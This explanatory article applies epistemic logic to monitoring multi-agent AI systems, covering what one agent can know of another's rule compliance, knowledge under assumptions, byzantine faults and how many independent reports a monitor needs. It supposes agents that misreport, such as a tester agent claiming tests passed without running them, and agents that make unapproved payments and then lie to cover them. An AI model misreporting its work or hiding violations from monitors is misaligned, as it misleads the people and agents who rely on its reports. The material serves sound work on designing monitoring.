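# What AI agents can know about each other's rule-following, and what this means for monitoring

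## What does it mean for one agent to know that another follows the rules?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, machines or people that act in the same environment, each on the information it has. For example, a company might use one AI agent to write code, another to answer customers and a third to pay bills, with each seeing only part of what the others do. The agents in such a system work under rules, often called "norms" in the technical literature, which divide an agent's possible behaviour into permitted and forbidden. An agent complies with a rule when it stays within what the rule permits, and otherwise violates it. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, addresses what one agent can know about another's compliance. Computer scientists have applied it to networks of machines since the 1980s. The question matters for monitoring because an agent can judge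 another's conduct only on the information it has.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, share a codebase and a log, and work under the rule "no payment without prior approval". C grants approvals and sends them to B in direct messages that A does not see. B makes payments, and the payment software records each one in the log. A maintains the code and reads the log. C could read the log but has not opened it today. One invoice has come in, and A wonders whether B complies with the rule.

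### Four possible runs

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) supplied a standard way to make A's question precise. It represents a system as the set of all its possible runs, where a run is one complete history of the whole system. At each moment of a run, every agent has a local state, which consists of what it has seen, received and done. As a rule of thumb, *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) includes in the local state the local information that the agent may use when it decides what to do next. For a language-model agent, this is roughly the text in its context. A file that the agent could open but has not opened is not part of its local state, so C's local state contains nothing about today's payments.

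Two situations are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same in both. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. In symbols, write $(r,t)$ for the moment $t$ in run $r$, $r_i(t)$ for agent $i$'s local state at that moment, and $K_i\varphi$ for "agent $i$ knows $\varphi$". Then:

$$K_i\varphi \text{ is true at } (r,t) \text{ exactly if } \varphi \text{ is true at every } (r',t') \text{ with } r'_i(t') = r_i(t).$$

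Suppose that only four runs are possible, and compare them at the end of the day.

| Run | C approved first | B paid | B's conduct | What A has to go on | What C has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | compliant | a payment in the log | its own approval |
| 2 | no | yes | violation | a payment in the log | no approval given |
| 3 | yes | no | compliant | no payment in the log | its own approval |
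| 4 | no | no | compliant | no payment in the log | no approval given |

In run 1, A sees a payment, but A would also see one in run 2, where B breaks the rule, so A does not know that B complied. In runs 3 and 4, A does know this, because B paid nothing and so had no chance to break the rule. In runs 1 and 3, C has approved the invoice and therefore knows that B has complied, but does not know whether B paid. In run 2, neither A nor C knows that B has broken the rule.

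*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) defines a norm, or rule, as a subset of the possible runs, and a run complies if it is in that subset. The payment rule is the set containing runs 1, 3 and 4. The paper treats a monitor (any person, program or agent that judges from observations whether someone broke a rule) as something that narrows the possible runs to a set of candidates. The verdict is "violation" if all the candidates break the rule, "compliance" if they all comply, and "undecided" if they are mixed. As a monitor, A can return "compliance" or "undecided" on these four runs, but never "violation".

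Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Extending interpreted systems with some deontic concepts*, label states instead, sorting each agent's local states into allowed and disallowed ones. They mention labelling runs as an alternative but don't explore it. Labelling runs is more convenient for the payment rule because the order of events matters. A state that records only "approved" and "paid" would be the same whether the approval came before the payment or an hour after it.

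Knowledge in this sense does not require a mind. Moses applies the term to the switch of a bed lamp, which in the ON position knows that the lamp is shining, provided that the system has no run in which the bulb has burnt out. The definition also credits an agent with every logical consequence of what it knows. Davis and Morgenstern (1993) object in *Epistemic Logic and its Applications* that, by this standard, anyone who knew the axioms of a mathematical field would know all its theorems. The definition therefore sets an upper limit on what a real agent can know. If A knows that B complied, the answer follows from A's local state, though a particular language model might still fail to work it out. Saying that A does not know is a much stronger claim, because it means that no reasoning from A's local state could reach a safe conclusion.

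Knowledge in this sense matters to a designer even though the payment rule mentions only approvals and payments. The reason is what Moses calls the knowledge of preconditions principle: if a condition is necessary for an action, then *knowing* that the condition holds is also necessary for the action. Suppose B pays without knowing that C has approved. Then there is a possible situation, indistinguishable to B, in which C has not approved. If B's local state alone determines whether it pays, B also pays in that situation and breaks the rule. So if B complies in every possible run, it must know of the approval whenever it pays. Moses's example is a cash machine that turns away a customer with plenty of money because it has lost its connection to the bank and can't check the balance.

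The principle also applies to whoever enforces the rule. Moses considers a legal system that must jail only the guilty, and concludes that the judge has to know that the person committed the crime. A is in the same position as the judge if the deployment must suspend B only when B has made an unapproved payment. A may not suspend B in run 2, because A cannot rule out that it is in run 1.

### So far, from now on, and by disposition

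"B complies" can mean that B has not broken the rule so far, that B will not break it, or that B is disposed to follow it. People easily confuse these claims, and A's observations provide different evidence about each.

"B has not broken the rule so far" can be true at noon and false at one o'clock. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) contrasts transient facts like this with facts about runs, which are true at every moment of a run or at none. "B complies from beginning to end" is a fact about the run, so whether it is true at noon depends partly on what B does that afternoon, which nobody has seen yet.

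If A establishes that B made even one unapproved payment, it nevertheless knows that B has broken the payment rule for the whole run. The rule is what Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, call a safety property, meaning that any execution that breaks it does so at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. A later approval doesn't help because the rule requires approval before payment. If A instead checks a thousand payments and finds that all were approved, it knows only that B has not broken the rule so far. A's observations are still consistent with runs in which B makes payment number 1,001 without approval, unless something about the system excludes those runs.

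An agent can lose even its knowledge of the past. As *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* points out, an agent's local state need not encode its earlier local states; perfect recall is an additional assumption. Suppose A verified Monday's payments, and an operator then cleared A's context and left it no notes. On Tuesday, A no longer knows that Monday's payments were in order.

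Another difficulty is that B's log may not show whether B is disposed to follow the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* gives the example of a glass vase, which is fragile because it is likely to shatter if someone drops it. The entry explains that philosophers usually describe a disposition by a stimulus and a characteristic manifestation. For B, the stimulus would be an unapproved invoice, and the manifestation would be holding back the payment. If no unapproved invoice ever arrives, B complies throughout whatever its disposition, and its log would look the same even if it were disposed to pay every invoice it received.

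Halpern and Moses define a protocol as a function from an agent's local state to its actions. A careful B and a careless B have different protocols, but the difference may show only in runs that never take place. So a disposition is closer to a fact about the whole set of runs than to a fact about any one of them, and A observes only one run.

Having the disposition to follow a rule also doesn't guarantee future compliance. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* restates an account by the philosopher David Lewis, on which a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it has an intrinsic property that would produce that response as long as the thing kept the property. Lewis added this last condition to handle "finkish" cases, in which the stimulus itself removes the property. Suppose B follows the rule only because of one line in its instructions,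 and an unapproved invoice arrives with an attachment so long that the line drops out of B's context. B then pays the invoice, even though it was disposed to follow the rule on Lewis's account. Dispositions also come and go in more ordinary ways, as Lewis remarks in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), where his examples include glass-blowers who anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. A change to B's model or instructions between a test on Monday and a payment on Friday could create or remove its disposition to follow the rule.

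A therefore needs evidence beyond the log of ordinary business to learn about B's disposition. It could send B an unapproved invoice and see what B does. This trial shows how B behaves in the local state it creates, and the result carries over to real invoices only if B cannot tell them from the trial or treats both alike. A could also look for the property that produces the behaviour, for instance by reading B's instructions and the payment code in the shared codebase, which would provide a type of evidence that a clean record cannot.

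### Belief, and what a group knows

Most of what A thinks about B will be belief, which, unlike knowledge, can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* mentions that belief can be modeled as a sufficiently high probability. Suppose A believes anything it gives a probability above 95%, and past audits found that C had approved 98% of B's payments beforehand. When A sees a payment, it believes that B complied, both in run 1 and in run 2, where the belief is false. If 100 payments are independent and each has a 98% chance of being in order, the chance that all of them are is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. So A can reasonably believe of each payment that B complied, but should doubt that B complied every time.

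When there are several agents, "the group knows" might mean different things. Halpern and Moses arrange these meanings in a hierarchy, and the same four runs are enough to distinguish its levels.

Distributed knowledge is what someone would know if they had all the agents' local states. Formally, one takes the intersection of the sets of situations that each agent considers possible. In run 2, A's local state is compatible with runs 1 and 2, and C's with runs 2 and 4. Only run 2 is in both sets, so A and C have distributed knowledge that B broke the rule, although neither of them knows it. If they pooled their information, at least one of them would know it.

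Mutual knowledge means that every agent knows the statement. In run 3, A knows from the absence of a payment that B complied, C knows it because it approved the invoice, and B knows what it did. But A cannot tell run 3 from run 4, and in run 4 C does not know that B complied. So in run 3 A does not know that C knows B complied. Davis and Morgenstern use "mutual knowledge" differently, as another name for common knowledge, which is much stronger.

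A statement is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses give an equivalent test that avoids checking infinitely many levels. It uses a graph with a line between two situations whenever some agent in the group cannot tell them apart. A statement is common knowledge in a situation exactly when it is true in every situation reachable from there along the lines. Here, A cannot tell run 1 from run 2, or run 3 from run 4. C cannot tell run 1 from run 3, or run 2 from run 4. The lines form a square, so run 2, where B does not comply, is reachable from every run. B's compliance is therefore not common knowledge in any of the four runs, even run 3, where all three agents know about it.

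The agents do have common knowledge of whatever holds in all four runs, such as the fact that C's approvals go to B by direct message. Halpern and Moses, following the psychologists Clark and Marshall, distinguish two ways to reach common knowledge. One is membership in a community, as when all licensed drivers know what a red light means. For machines, the counterpart is information that someone put into each of them before they joined the system, and the payment rule could become common knowledge this way. The other is being present together at an event, such as an announcement to everyone at once, for which messages between machines are a poor substitute. If all the agents' knowledge came from one shared memory, the levels of the hierarchy would coincide, but a log that C has not opened is not shared memory in this sense. The difference between levels matters when agents have to act together,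 because Moses proves that strictly simultaneous action requires common knowledge of its preconditions. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) offers a modified notion of common knowledge for settings that unfold over time, where the traditional kind may not arise.

### Seeing, being told, and having a guarantee

A can learn that B complied only if something rules out the runs in which B did not. A can see what B does, someone can tell A about it, or the system can be built so that the violation is impossible.

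How much A can see depends on what the log records. If the log records only payments, A cannot tell runs 1 and 2 apart. If it also recorded the direct messages from C to B, with reliable times, A could tell all four runs apart and would know of any violation when it read the entries.

A message from C can close the same gap. Suppose that C writes to A at the end of the day, "I approved nothing." In run 2, A has already seen the payment, so it now knows that B broke the rule, provided that C sends such a message only when it is true. But if there is also a possible run in which C approved the invoice and then denied it, out of malice or because of a garbled memory, that run fits A's local state too, and A again cannot tell whether B broke the rule. C's testimony about B therefore gives A knowledge only to the extent that A has some assurance about C. If any agent, including A, may be faulty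 in any way, formal impossibility results show that much of this knowledge is unattainable.

A guarantee can let one agent know that another complied without observing the particular case. Suppose that the payment software refuses every transfer that C has not already approved. Run 2 is then impossible, which leaves runs 1, 3 and 4. When A sees the same payment in the log as before, it now knows that B complied and that C approved, though it never saw C's message. Because B complies in every remaining run, B's compliance is common knowledge among all three agents.

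What an agent knows depends on which other runs were possible, as well as on the run that actually occurs. Moses illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob and that arrives one step later. Alice knows at that moment that it has arrived if every message always takes exactly one step, but not if messages can get lost or take longer. According to *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications*, one cannot tell how a test for knowledge turns out without being given the other possible runs. An instruction such as "ship the goods once you know that B complied" is therefore incomplete until someone has settled what else could have happened.

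Guarantees are powerful for this reason, but they are also easy to abuse. If a modeller includes only runs in which every agent follows its protocol, then, as Moses notes, the agents follow it in all the runs they consider possible. They "know" that the others comply because the modeller assumed it. If the payment software has a second route that skips the check, run 2 was possible all along, and A only believed that B complied. That belief was true if the actual run was run 1 and false if it was run 2. A could not have discovered by reflecting on its own state that it had a belief rather than knowledge. Davis and Morgenstern describe someone who firmly believes that the world is flat. He does not know that it is flat, and he also does not know that his belief falls short of knowledge. A can do a little better by reading the check in the shared codebase, but it would still need to find out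 whether that is the code that is running.

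## What can an agent know if it assumes that others follow the rules?

Agents that work together usually take each other's compliance for granted and draw conclusions from it. When A sees a payment in the log, it may conclude that C approved the invoice, because B would not have paid otherwise. A doesn't know this, since the log looks the same in run 2, where C approved nothing. But A knows the weaker claim that if B followed the rule, then C approved the invoice. Lomuscio and Sergot built a logic for such conclusions.

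### Knowledge under an assumption

Lomuscio and Sergot call an agent's allowed local states green and its disallowed ones red. After the payment in run 2, B is in a red state because its history contains a payment with no approval before it. A red state need not involve misconduct, and their examples include a system crash. They leave time out and work with global states. A global state $g$ gives the local state of every agent and of the environment at one moment. Agent $i$'s local state in $g$ is written $l_i(g)$, and the set of agent $j$'s green states is written $G_j$.

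Their first operator, $O_j\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ is true in every global state $g$ in which $j$ functions correctly, that is, where $l_j(g)$ is in $G_j$. The letter O comes from the logic of obligation, but Lomuscio and Sergot warn against reading the formula as "$j$ is obliged to bring about $\varphi$". In the payment example, "if B paid, C had approved" is true in every state in which B is green, but false in some states in which B is not.

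The second operator, $\hat{K}_i^j\varphi$, expresses what $i$ knows on the assumption that $j$ functions correctly. For plain knowledge, $\varphi$ must be true at every $g'$ with $l_i(g') = l_i(g)$. The new operator adds one clause:

$$\hat{K}_i^j\varphi \text{ is true at } g \text{ exactly if } \varphi \text{ is true at every } g' \text{ with } l_i(g') = l_i(g) \text{ and } l_j(g') \in G_j.$$

To assume that $j$ follows the rules, agent $i$ ignores the situations in which $j$ malfunctions and considers what is true in the rest. Knowing $\varphi$ under this assumption is the same as knowing, without it, that if $j$ is in a green state, then $\varphi$.

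When A sees a payment, its local state is consistent with both run 1 and run 2. B is green only in run 1, when C approved the invoice. So in both runs, on the assumption that B functions correctly, A "knows" that C approved the invoice, even though C did not approve it in run 2.

As the example shows, the new operator loses axiom T, which states that whatever an agent knows is true. Plain knowledge satisfies T because the actual situation is always among those that fit the agent's local state. The assumption excludes the actual situation whenever $j$ is in fact malfunctioning, so the agent's conclusions can then be false. The operator keeps axiom K, so an agent that concludes both $\varphi$ and "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" under the assumption also concludes $\psi$. It also keeps the introspection axioms, 4 and 5. If an agent reaches a conclusion under the assumption, it also concludes under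 the assumption that it has reached it, and if it doesn't reach a conclusion, it concludes under the assumption that it hasn't. Lomuscio and Sergot also show that $\hat{K}_i^j\varphi$ is equivalent to $K_i\hat{K}_i^j\varphi$. A can therefore know, in the plain sense, what follows if B complied, but it can't tell whether B did.

Sometimes A's local state fits only situations in which B is red. If A assumes that B complied, the set of situations left to consider is then empty, a possibility that Governatori, Lomuscio and Sergot point out in *A tableux system for Deontic Interpreted Systems*. Every statement, even a contradiction, is true throughout an empty set. Suppose that in run 2 C reliably tells A that it approved nothing. On the assumption that B complied, A now "knows" both that C approved the invoice and that C did not. A can discover from this contradiction that the assumption is false,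 but only if it looks for contradictions.

A closely related operator is conditional on the agent's own correctness. *Communication Modalities* (2024) calls it belief and attributes the idea to Moses. Agent $i$ believes $\varphi$ if it knows that $\varphi$ is true provided that $i$ itself is correct. Such beliefs are true whenever the agent is correct. With $\hat{K}_i^j$, agent $i$ can be correct and still be wrong about $\varphi$ if $j$ is not correct.

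### The bit transmission problem

Lomuscio and Sergot's *Deontic Interpreted Systems* applies the operator to a standard example from distributed computing. A sender S wants to get one bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver R and to know that R has it. The channel between them may lose any message in either direction but never alters one. It is also fair, meaning that a message sent again and again eventually gets through. S keeps sending the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. R sends nothing until the bit arrives, and from then on it keeps sending acknowledgements.

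Governatori and colleagues derive what S knows from four facts, which hold in every state as long as R keeps to the protocol:

- If an acknowledgement has reached S, then S knows that it has.
- S knows the value of the bit.
- If the bit has reached R, then R knows its value.
- If an acknowledgement has reached S, then the bit has reached R.

Suppose that the bit is 1 and S has received an acknowledgement. Both facts hold in every situation that fits S's local state, so in each of these situations the bit must have reached R, and R knows that it is 1. S therefore knows that R knows that the bit is 1, even though the channel is unreliable. However, R never learns whether an acknowledgement arrived, because S never answers one.

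Now suppose that R may break the protocol by acknowledging a bit that it never got. An acknowledgement then guarantees that R has the bit only in states where R functions correctly. When S receives an acknowledgement, its local state is consistent both with R having the bit and with R having sent the acknowledgement without it. S therefore no longer knows that R has the bit, even in runs where R follows the protocol.

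If S considers only the situations in which R is green, every acknowledgement again implies that the bit arrived, and the rest of the derivation goes through as before. So S knows, *assuming that R functions correctly*, that R knows the value of the bit. If R did send a false acknowledgement, S reaches the same conclusion and is wrong. Because of this mistake, S also stops sending the bit, when continuing to send it would have corrected the problem.

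The assumption has to cover R's past as well as its present. If R returned to a green state right after a false acknowledgement, R could be green while S had an acknowledgement and R had no bit, and the derivation would fail. *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's* (Raimondi and Lomuscio) avoids this by giving R a red state which records that it acknowledged at some point without having received anything.

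Some violations leave plain knowledge intact. Raimondi and Lomuscio wrote a model checker, a program that tests whether a formula holds in every state the system can reach, and ran it on two faulty receivers. With a receiver that sometimes fails to send an acknowledgement it owes, S still knew that R knew the bit whenever an acknowledgement arrived. With the receiver that sends false acknowledgements, S knew this only under the assumption that R was following the rules. Each check took less than a tenth of a second, on a toy system with about 2,000 combinations of local states and actions.

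The two faults differ because S infers something from an acknowledgement but nothing from silence. If an acknowledgement is missing, S only keeps sending for longer. Omission would be the dangerous fault in a deployment where agents take silence to mean that all is well, for example when they have received no alarm from B.

Lomuscio and Sergot (2002), in *The bit transmission problem revisited*, also tried a repair by adding a controller, a third agent meant to enforce the protocol. In the version they describe in *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, the controller watches the channel, cannot see R's internal state, and blocks any false acknowledgement. S then knows that R knows the bit, on the assumption that the controller works correctly, and no longer has to assume anything about R. This is an improvement if the controller is simpler than R or easier to inspect. The payment software that refuses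 unapproved transfers is a controller in this sense.

### One violation upstream

Most of what agents in a pipeline "know" about earlier steps is knowledge under an assumption. Suppose that one agent tests new code and reports the result, a second releases code that has passed, and a third tells customers that a bug is fixed. The third agent's conclusion depends on both of the others. Lomuscio and Sergot's operator covers this case because its assumption can be about a group of agents. They also point out that "the system is functioning correctly" can mean that the environment is, that at least one agent is, or that all of them are. The third agent has to assume the last of these about the tester and the releaser. Including more agents in the assumption lets it conclude more, but a fault in any one of them makes the assumption false.

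Now suppose the tester reports a pass without running the tests. The second agent releases the code and the third writes to the customers. Both follow their own rules, and both have the same local states they would have had if the tests had run and passed, so neither can tell that anything is wrong, however carefully it reasons. If the code happens to work, the message to the customers is true but still unfounded. The agreement between the two later agents adds no evidence, since both rely on the same report.

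The problem gets worse if agents drop the condition when they pass a conclusion on. The second agent is entitled to say only "the code passed, if the tester did its job", but it will probably just say "the code passed". If someone later discovers that the tester did not do its job, only an agent that kept the condition can find the conclusions that depended on the tester and withdraw them. Dong (2024), in *Permissible Knowledge Pooling*, describes an arrangement in which agents share only what they know in the plain sense, so what one agent knows with another's input is always true. A pipeline has this property only if something prevents its agents from reporting what they do not know.

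### Which rules are in force?

A must also know what the rules are to assume that B follows them. Suppose A joined the deployment late and nobody told it whether every payment needs approval or only those above $1,000. If C has approved every invoice in advance so far, even a complete log of approvals and payments fits both rules, so A can't yet tell whether a small unapproved payment would be a violation.

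Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) study this problem in *Normative Multiagent Systems* for rules that may change with circumstances. In their model, a system of rules has an internal state. It forbids certain combinations of actions depending on that state and the state of the world, and it updates its internal state as events unfold. They show why this memory can be necessary using an example with one producer, who makes one item at a time, and two consumers who both want it. A rule without memory must treat the same situation the same way every time. It can exclude the first consumer, exclude the second, or let the producer choose. The first two options leave one consumer with nothing forever, and the third lets the producer do the same. A rule that keeps track of whose turn it is avoids this.

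A newcomer to such a system does not see the rules and sees only part of what happens. It does have a list of the systems of rules that might apply, exactly one of which is in force. Huang and colleagues then ask two questions:

- *Guaranteed recognition*: will the newcomer always work out which system is in force, however it behaves? Formally, there must be a number $k$ such that, after any history of at least $k$ steps, the newcomer's observations fit only the actual system.
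- *Possible recognition*: can the newcomer find a way to work it out? Formally, there must be at least one history after which its observations fit only the actual system.

Their example extends the market to one producer, four consumers and a newcomer, consumer 5. All five consumers want the same item and ask for it again as soon as they receive it. The producer may follow a rotation, serving consumers in a fixed order, or a queue, serving whoever has waited longest. The newcomer can see who currently has a request open with the producer. Under the rotation, it sees the producer serve 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 1 again. Under the queue, it sees the same order, because each consumer goes to the back after receiving an item. The observations stay identical forever, so the newcomer can never recognize which rule the producer follows.

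Next, Huang and colleagues allow the newcomer to cancel its request and ask again. Under the queue, doing so sends the newcomer to the back, so the producer serves other consumers between number 4 and the newcomer. Under the rotation, the newcomer still comes directly after number 4. If the newcomer cancels and asks again at least twice, it can tell the rules apart. Recognition therefore becomes possible, but it is not guaranteed, because the newcomer might never try this.

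Moving the rotation two places at a time guarantees that the newcomer can recognise it. With five consumers, the order becomes 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, which the newcomer can distinguish from the queue without doing anything special. But making a rule easier to recognise can also make it work less well. With an even number of consumers, all of them waiting, the same formula repeatedly serves one half and never serves the other.

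Guaranteed recognition is easier to check than possible recognition, even though it is the stronger guarantee. A computer can test for it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The test runs the actual system side by side with each alternative, keeps only pairs of histories that look the same to the newcomer, and checks whether any such pair can go on forever. Testing for possible recognition is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for any of these problems. This test is slow because it has to follow the whole set of situations that fit the newcomer's observations, and the number of such sets can grow exponentially. Huang and colleagues suggest running the quick test first and using the slow one only if the system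 fails it. Deciding whether any system of rules can achieve a given objective is harder still. It is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case it takes exponential time.

These results measure size by the number of states, which would be enormous for agents whose local state is a long text. Possible recognition is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that some suitable history exists. A history includes the other agents' moves, which the newcomer does not control.

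A more basic limit is that no agent in this model can break a rule. Huang and colleagues leave rules that agents can choose to break for future work. If the producer could break rules, a newcomer who saw it serve consumer 3 directly after consumer 1 could not tell whether the rotation moves two places at a time or the producer had just violated a one-place rotation. The newcomer needs to know the rule to judge whether the producer complied, but it can learn the rule from behaviour only if it assumes compliance. It can avoid this problem if it learns the rule another way, for instance from instructions it received before it joined.

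## Can an agent know that others comply when any of them may be faulty?

So far, A has had reason to doubt B and C but not itself. We have assumed that if A remembered seeing a payment in the log, the log contained one. Roman Kuznets, Ulrich Schmid, Krisztina Fruzsa and others at TU Wien have studied what agents can know without this assumption.

Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019), in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a system whose agents share no clock and whose messages can get lost, arrive late or arrive in the wrong order. Up to $f$ agents may be byzantine, meaning that they can depart from their protocol in any way, and can also receive messages that nobody sent and remember doing things they never did. An agent is called correct if it has had no faults so far. The model treats malice and malfunction alike, because in both cases what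 the agent does can differ from what it records. For a language-model agent, a false perception would be something like a tool result in its context that no tool produced.

A correct agent follows its instructions, so it complies with every rule they contain. But a faulty agent hasn't necessarily broken any particular rule. Rincon Galeana and Schmid (2023), in *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, point out that a byzantine agent can behave exactly as a correct one would. They add that the agents usually know $f$, but not which of them are faulty.

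### The brain in a vat

If $f$ is at least 1, an agent can never know that a particular event took place, or that it is itself correct. This holds even in runs where every agent is correct, because the possibility of a fault is enough to rule out such knowledge. The proof uses the philosophers' thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which cannot tell that all its experiences are false.

Suppose that in run $r$, by time $t$, A has seen a payment in the log, received a message from C and edited a file. The proof constructs another run, $r'$, as follows:

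1. Start $r'$ in the same initial state as $r$.
2. Replace everything A observed with a false perception of the same thing. In $r'$, A records a payment that nobody made and a message that C never sent.
3. Replace everything A did with a false memory of doing it. In $r'$, A's record lists the edit, but A never touched the file.
4. Keep all the other agents idle until time $t$. In a system without a shared clock, an agent can be idle for any length of time without being faulty.
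5. Check that $r'$ is a possible run. Only A is faulty in it, which the bound $f$ permits.
6. Compare A's local state at time $t$ in the two runs. It is the same, so A cannot tell them apart.

Whatever A knows in $r$ must also be true in $r'$. But in $r'$ nobody made a payment, and A is faulty. So in $r$, A knows neither that the payment took place nor that A itself is correct.

*The Persistence of False Memory* (Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets, 2020) shows that the agents remain in the same position even if they share a perfect clock and every message arrives before the next tick. With a clock, an agent can work out how many rounds have passed, but only by assuming that it is itself correct.

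The same construction limits what A can know about B. In $r'$, B is idle but not faulty, so A can never know that B is faulty. To show that A can't know that B is correct, Schlögl and colleagues give B a fault in $r'$ that has no visible effect. This makes two agents faulty, so it requires $f \geq 2$. For $f = 1$, one can instead take a run without any faults and add an invisible fault to B alone. A's local state doesn't change, so in the original run A doesn't know that B is correct.

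A also can't know from its observations that B has followed the payment rule so far. Even if everything A has seen is in order, there is a possible run in which B, the only faulty agent, made one more payment without approval and A never found out.

An agent can still know that another complies if something guarantees it. Kuznets and colleagues' model includes an environment, which represents something like the laws of physics and always follows its rules. If the payment software that refuses unapproved transfers is part of the environment, A knows that B has followed the payment rule, even if A is a brain in a vat and everything else in its record is false. A loses this knowledge if the software is another agent that may be byzantine.

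### Faults can show, but correctness cannot

Although an agent can never know that it is correct, it can sometimes know that it is faulty. Suppose B's own record lists a payment with no approval before it. Either B made that payment against its instructions, or its record is false. B is faulty in both cases, so it can know this from the record alone. No record could prove that B is correct, because a faulty agent could have the same record even if none of the events in it happened.

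A can't know that B is faulty, but it can come to believe it, in a sense defined below. Schlögl and Schmid (2023), in *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, describe two kinds of message from B that are enough for this:

- *A message that no correct agent would ever send.* For example, B might give an account of its own history that contradicts its earlier account. It isn't enough for the message to be impossible in this particular run, because A would need to know what else happened in the run to notice.
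- *A confession.* If B were correct, it would say that it was faulty only if that were true, which is a contradiction. So B must be faulty, whether or not it was sincere.

A might have imagined the message, which is why it gains only belief.

A cannot know that another agent is correct, with one exception. If $f = 1$ and A knows that it is faulty itself, it also knows that all the others are correct, because at most one agent can be faulty. This exception would be of little use to a monitor.

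### Belief and hope

These results seem to rule out monitoring altogether. By the knowledge of preconditions principle, an agent that must suspend B only after an unapproved payment has to know that such a payment took place, and it never can. The solution in *Communication Modalities* is to let the agent act on belief, the operator mentioned earlier that is conditional on the agent's own correctness:

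$$B_i\varphi = K_i(\mathit{correct}_i \rightarrow \varphi).$$

A correct agent's beliefs are true, so it never suspends B by mistake when it acts on them. A faulty agent may suspend B wrongly, but it might do that whatever its instructions were. Agents can therefore follow the instruction "suspend B if you believe that B made an unapproved payment."

This sort of belief does not depend on high probability. Every agent believes that it is correct, since "if I am correct, then I am correct" is always true. An agent that knows it is faulty believes everything, including contradictions, since assuming that it is correct again leaves no situations to consider.

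Belief covers what A has seen for itself, but not yet what A learns from others. For this, the Vienna group introduced a weaker notion called hope:

$$H_i\varphi = \mathit{correct}_i \rightarrow B_i\varphi.$$

$H_i\varphi$ means that if agent $i$ is correct, then it believes $\varphi$. Suppose that agents are allowed to send a statement only if they believe it, and A receives $\varphi$ from B. If B is correct, then B believes $\varphi$. If B is faulty, it could have sent the message without believing $\varphi$, and A learns nothing about $\varphi$. If A doesn't know whether B is correct, the message lets it believe only $H_B\varphi$, and not yet $\varphi$.

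It would be wrong to say instead that A believes that B believes $\varphi$, because if B's perceptions are false, A can't tell what B perceived and so can't work out what B would conclude from it (Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid, 2021). Hope avoids this problem because it implies nothing about what a faulty B believes.

Schlögl and Schmid prove this result about messages for statements that stay true once they are true, such as "B has made an unapproved payment". "B has complied so far" doesn't qualify, because B may break the rule while the message is on its way. C can avoid this problem by specifying a time, as in "B complied until noon on Monday", but A then learns nothing about Monday afternoon.

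### Why $f+1$ independent sources are enough

Suppose $f+1$ different agents all tell A that $\varphi$ is true. At most $f$ of them are faulty, so at least one is correct, and a correct agent's beliefs are true. A can therefore believe $\varphi$ without working out which of them is correct. A still doesn't know $\varphi$, because it may have imagined all the messages.

The news often reaches A through intermediaries. If D tells C about a payment, C tells B and B tells A, then A has a chain of hopes: if B is correct, B believes that if C is correct, C believes that if D is correct, D believes there was a payment. A single faulty agent in this chain could have invented the payment. A therefore needs several disjoint chains, meaning that no agent appears in more than one.

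Schlögl and Schmid prove that A can believe $\varphi$ if it has more than $f - |F|$ disjoint chains for $\varphi$, none of which passes through an agent in $F$. Here $F$ is the set of agents that A already believes to be faulty, and $|F|$ is their number. At most $f - |F|$ other agents are faulty, and each can spoil only one chain, so at least one chain consists entirely of correct agents. If A does not yet believe anyone to be faulty, it needs $f+1$ chains.

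Counting messages instead of disjoint chains can badly mislead an agent. Kuznets and colleagues describe two investigators who each report to a decision-maker through three aides, with $f = 2$. Four of the aides send matching reports, and the other two, who are faulty, send false ones. The four matching reports are not enough, because the decision-maker needs three disjoint chains and every chain starts with one of the two investigators, so there are at most two. Both investigators might be compromised. The decision-maker might still be able to rule this out if the protocol made correct aides behave differently after receiving a false report.

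Kuznets and colleagues also give a condition that the flow of messages must meet. In a run without faults, for any $f$ agents other than A, a witness of the event must be able to reach A by a path that avoids all of them. An event with only one witness fails this test even for $f = 1$, since the witness might be the faulty agent. In the original payment example, C sends its approvals only to B, so a designer who wants A to be able to check them needs to let more agents see them.

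### A worked case with one faulty agent

Suppose C now sends a copy of every approval to a fourth agent, D, which keeps the accounts. At most one of the four agents is faulty, and the log is reliable. A sees a payment in the log and then receives three messages.

First, C writes, "I approved nothing." If B were correct, it would have paid only after receiving an approval from C, and if C were correct, it would not deny an approval it had sent. So A believes that one of them is faulty, but it doesn't know which. Since $f = 1$, A also believes that D is correct, even though D hasn't said anything yet.

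Next, B writes, "C sent me an approval." B would write this if it were correct, but it might also write it to cover up a violation, so the message doesn't help A tell whether B complied.

Finally, D writes, "C sent me a copy of the approval." B and D are two separate sources for the same statement, and $f+1$ is 2, so A can believe that C approved the invoice. C's denial was therefore false, which means C is the faulty agent and B complied with the rule.

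If D had received no copy, this would have proved nothing, because messages can get lost. With $f = 2$, even all three messages together would not be proof, since B and D might both be lying.

Schlögl and Schmid turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure. A starts a list of faulty agents with those it has directly caught or that have confessed. It then adds any agent reported as faulty through enough disjoint chains. Each addition lowers the number of chains A requires for the next, so A rechecks the other agents until the list stops growing. The procedure always ends after a bounded number of steps, and a correct agent never lists more than $f$ others.

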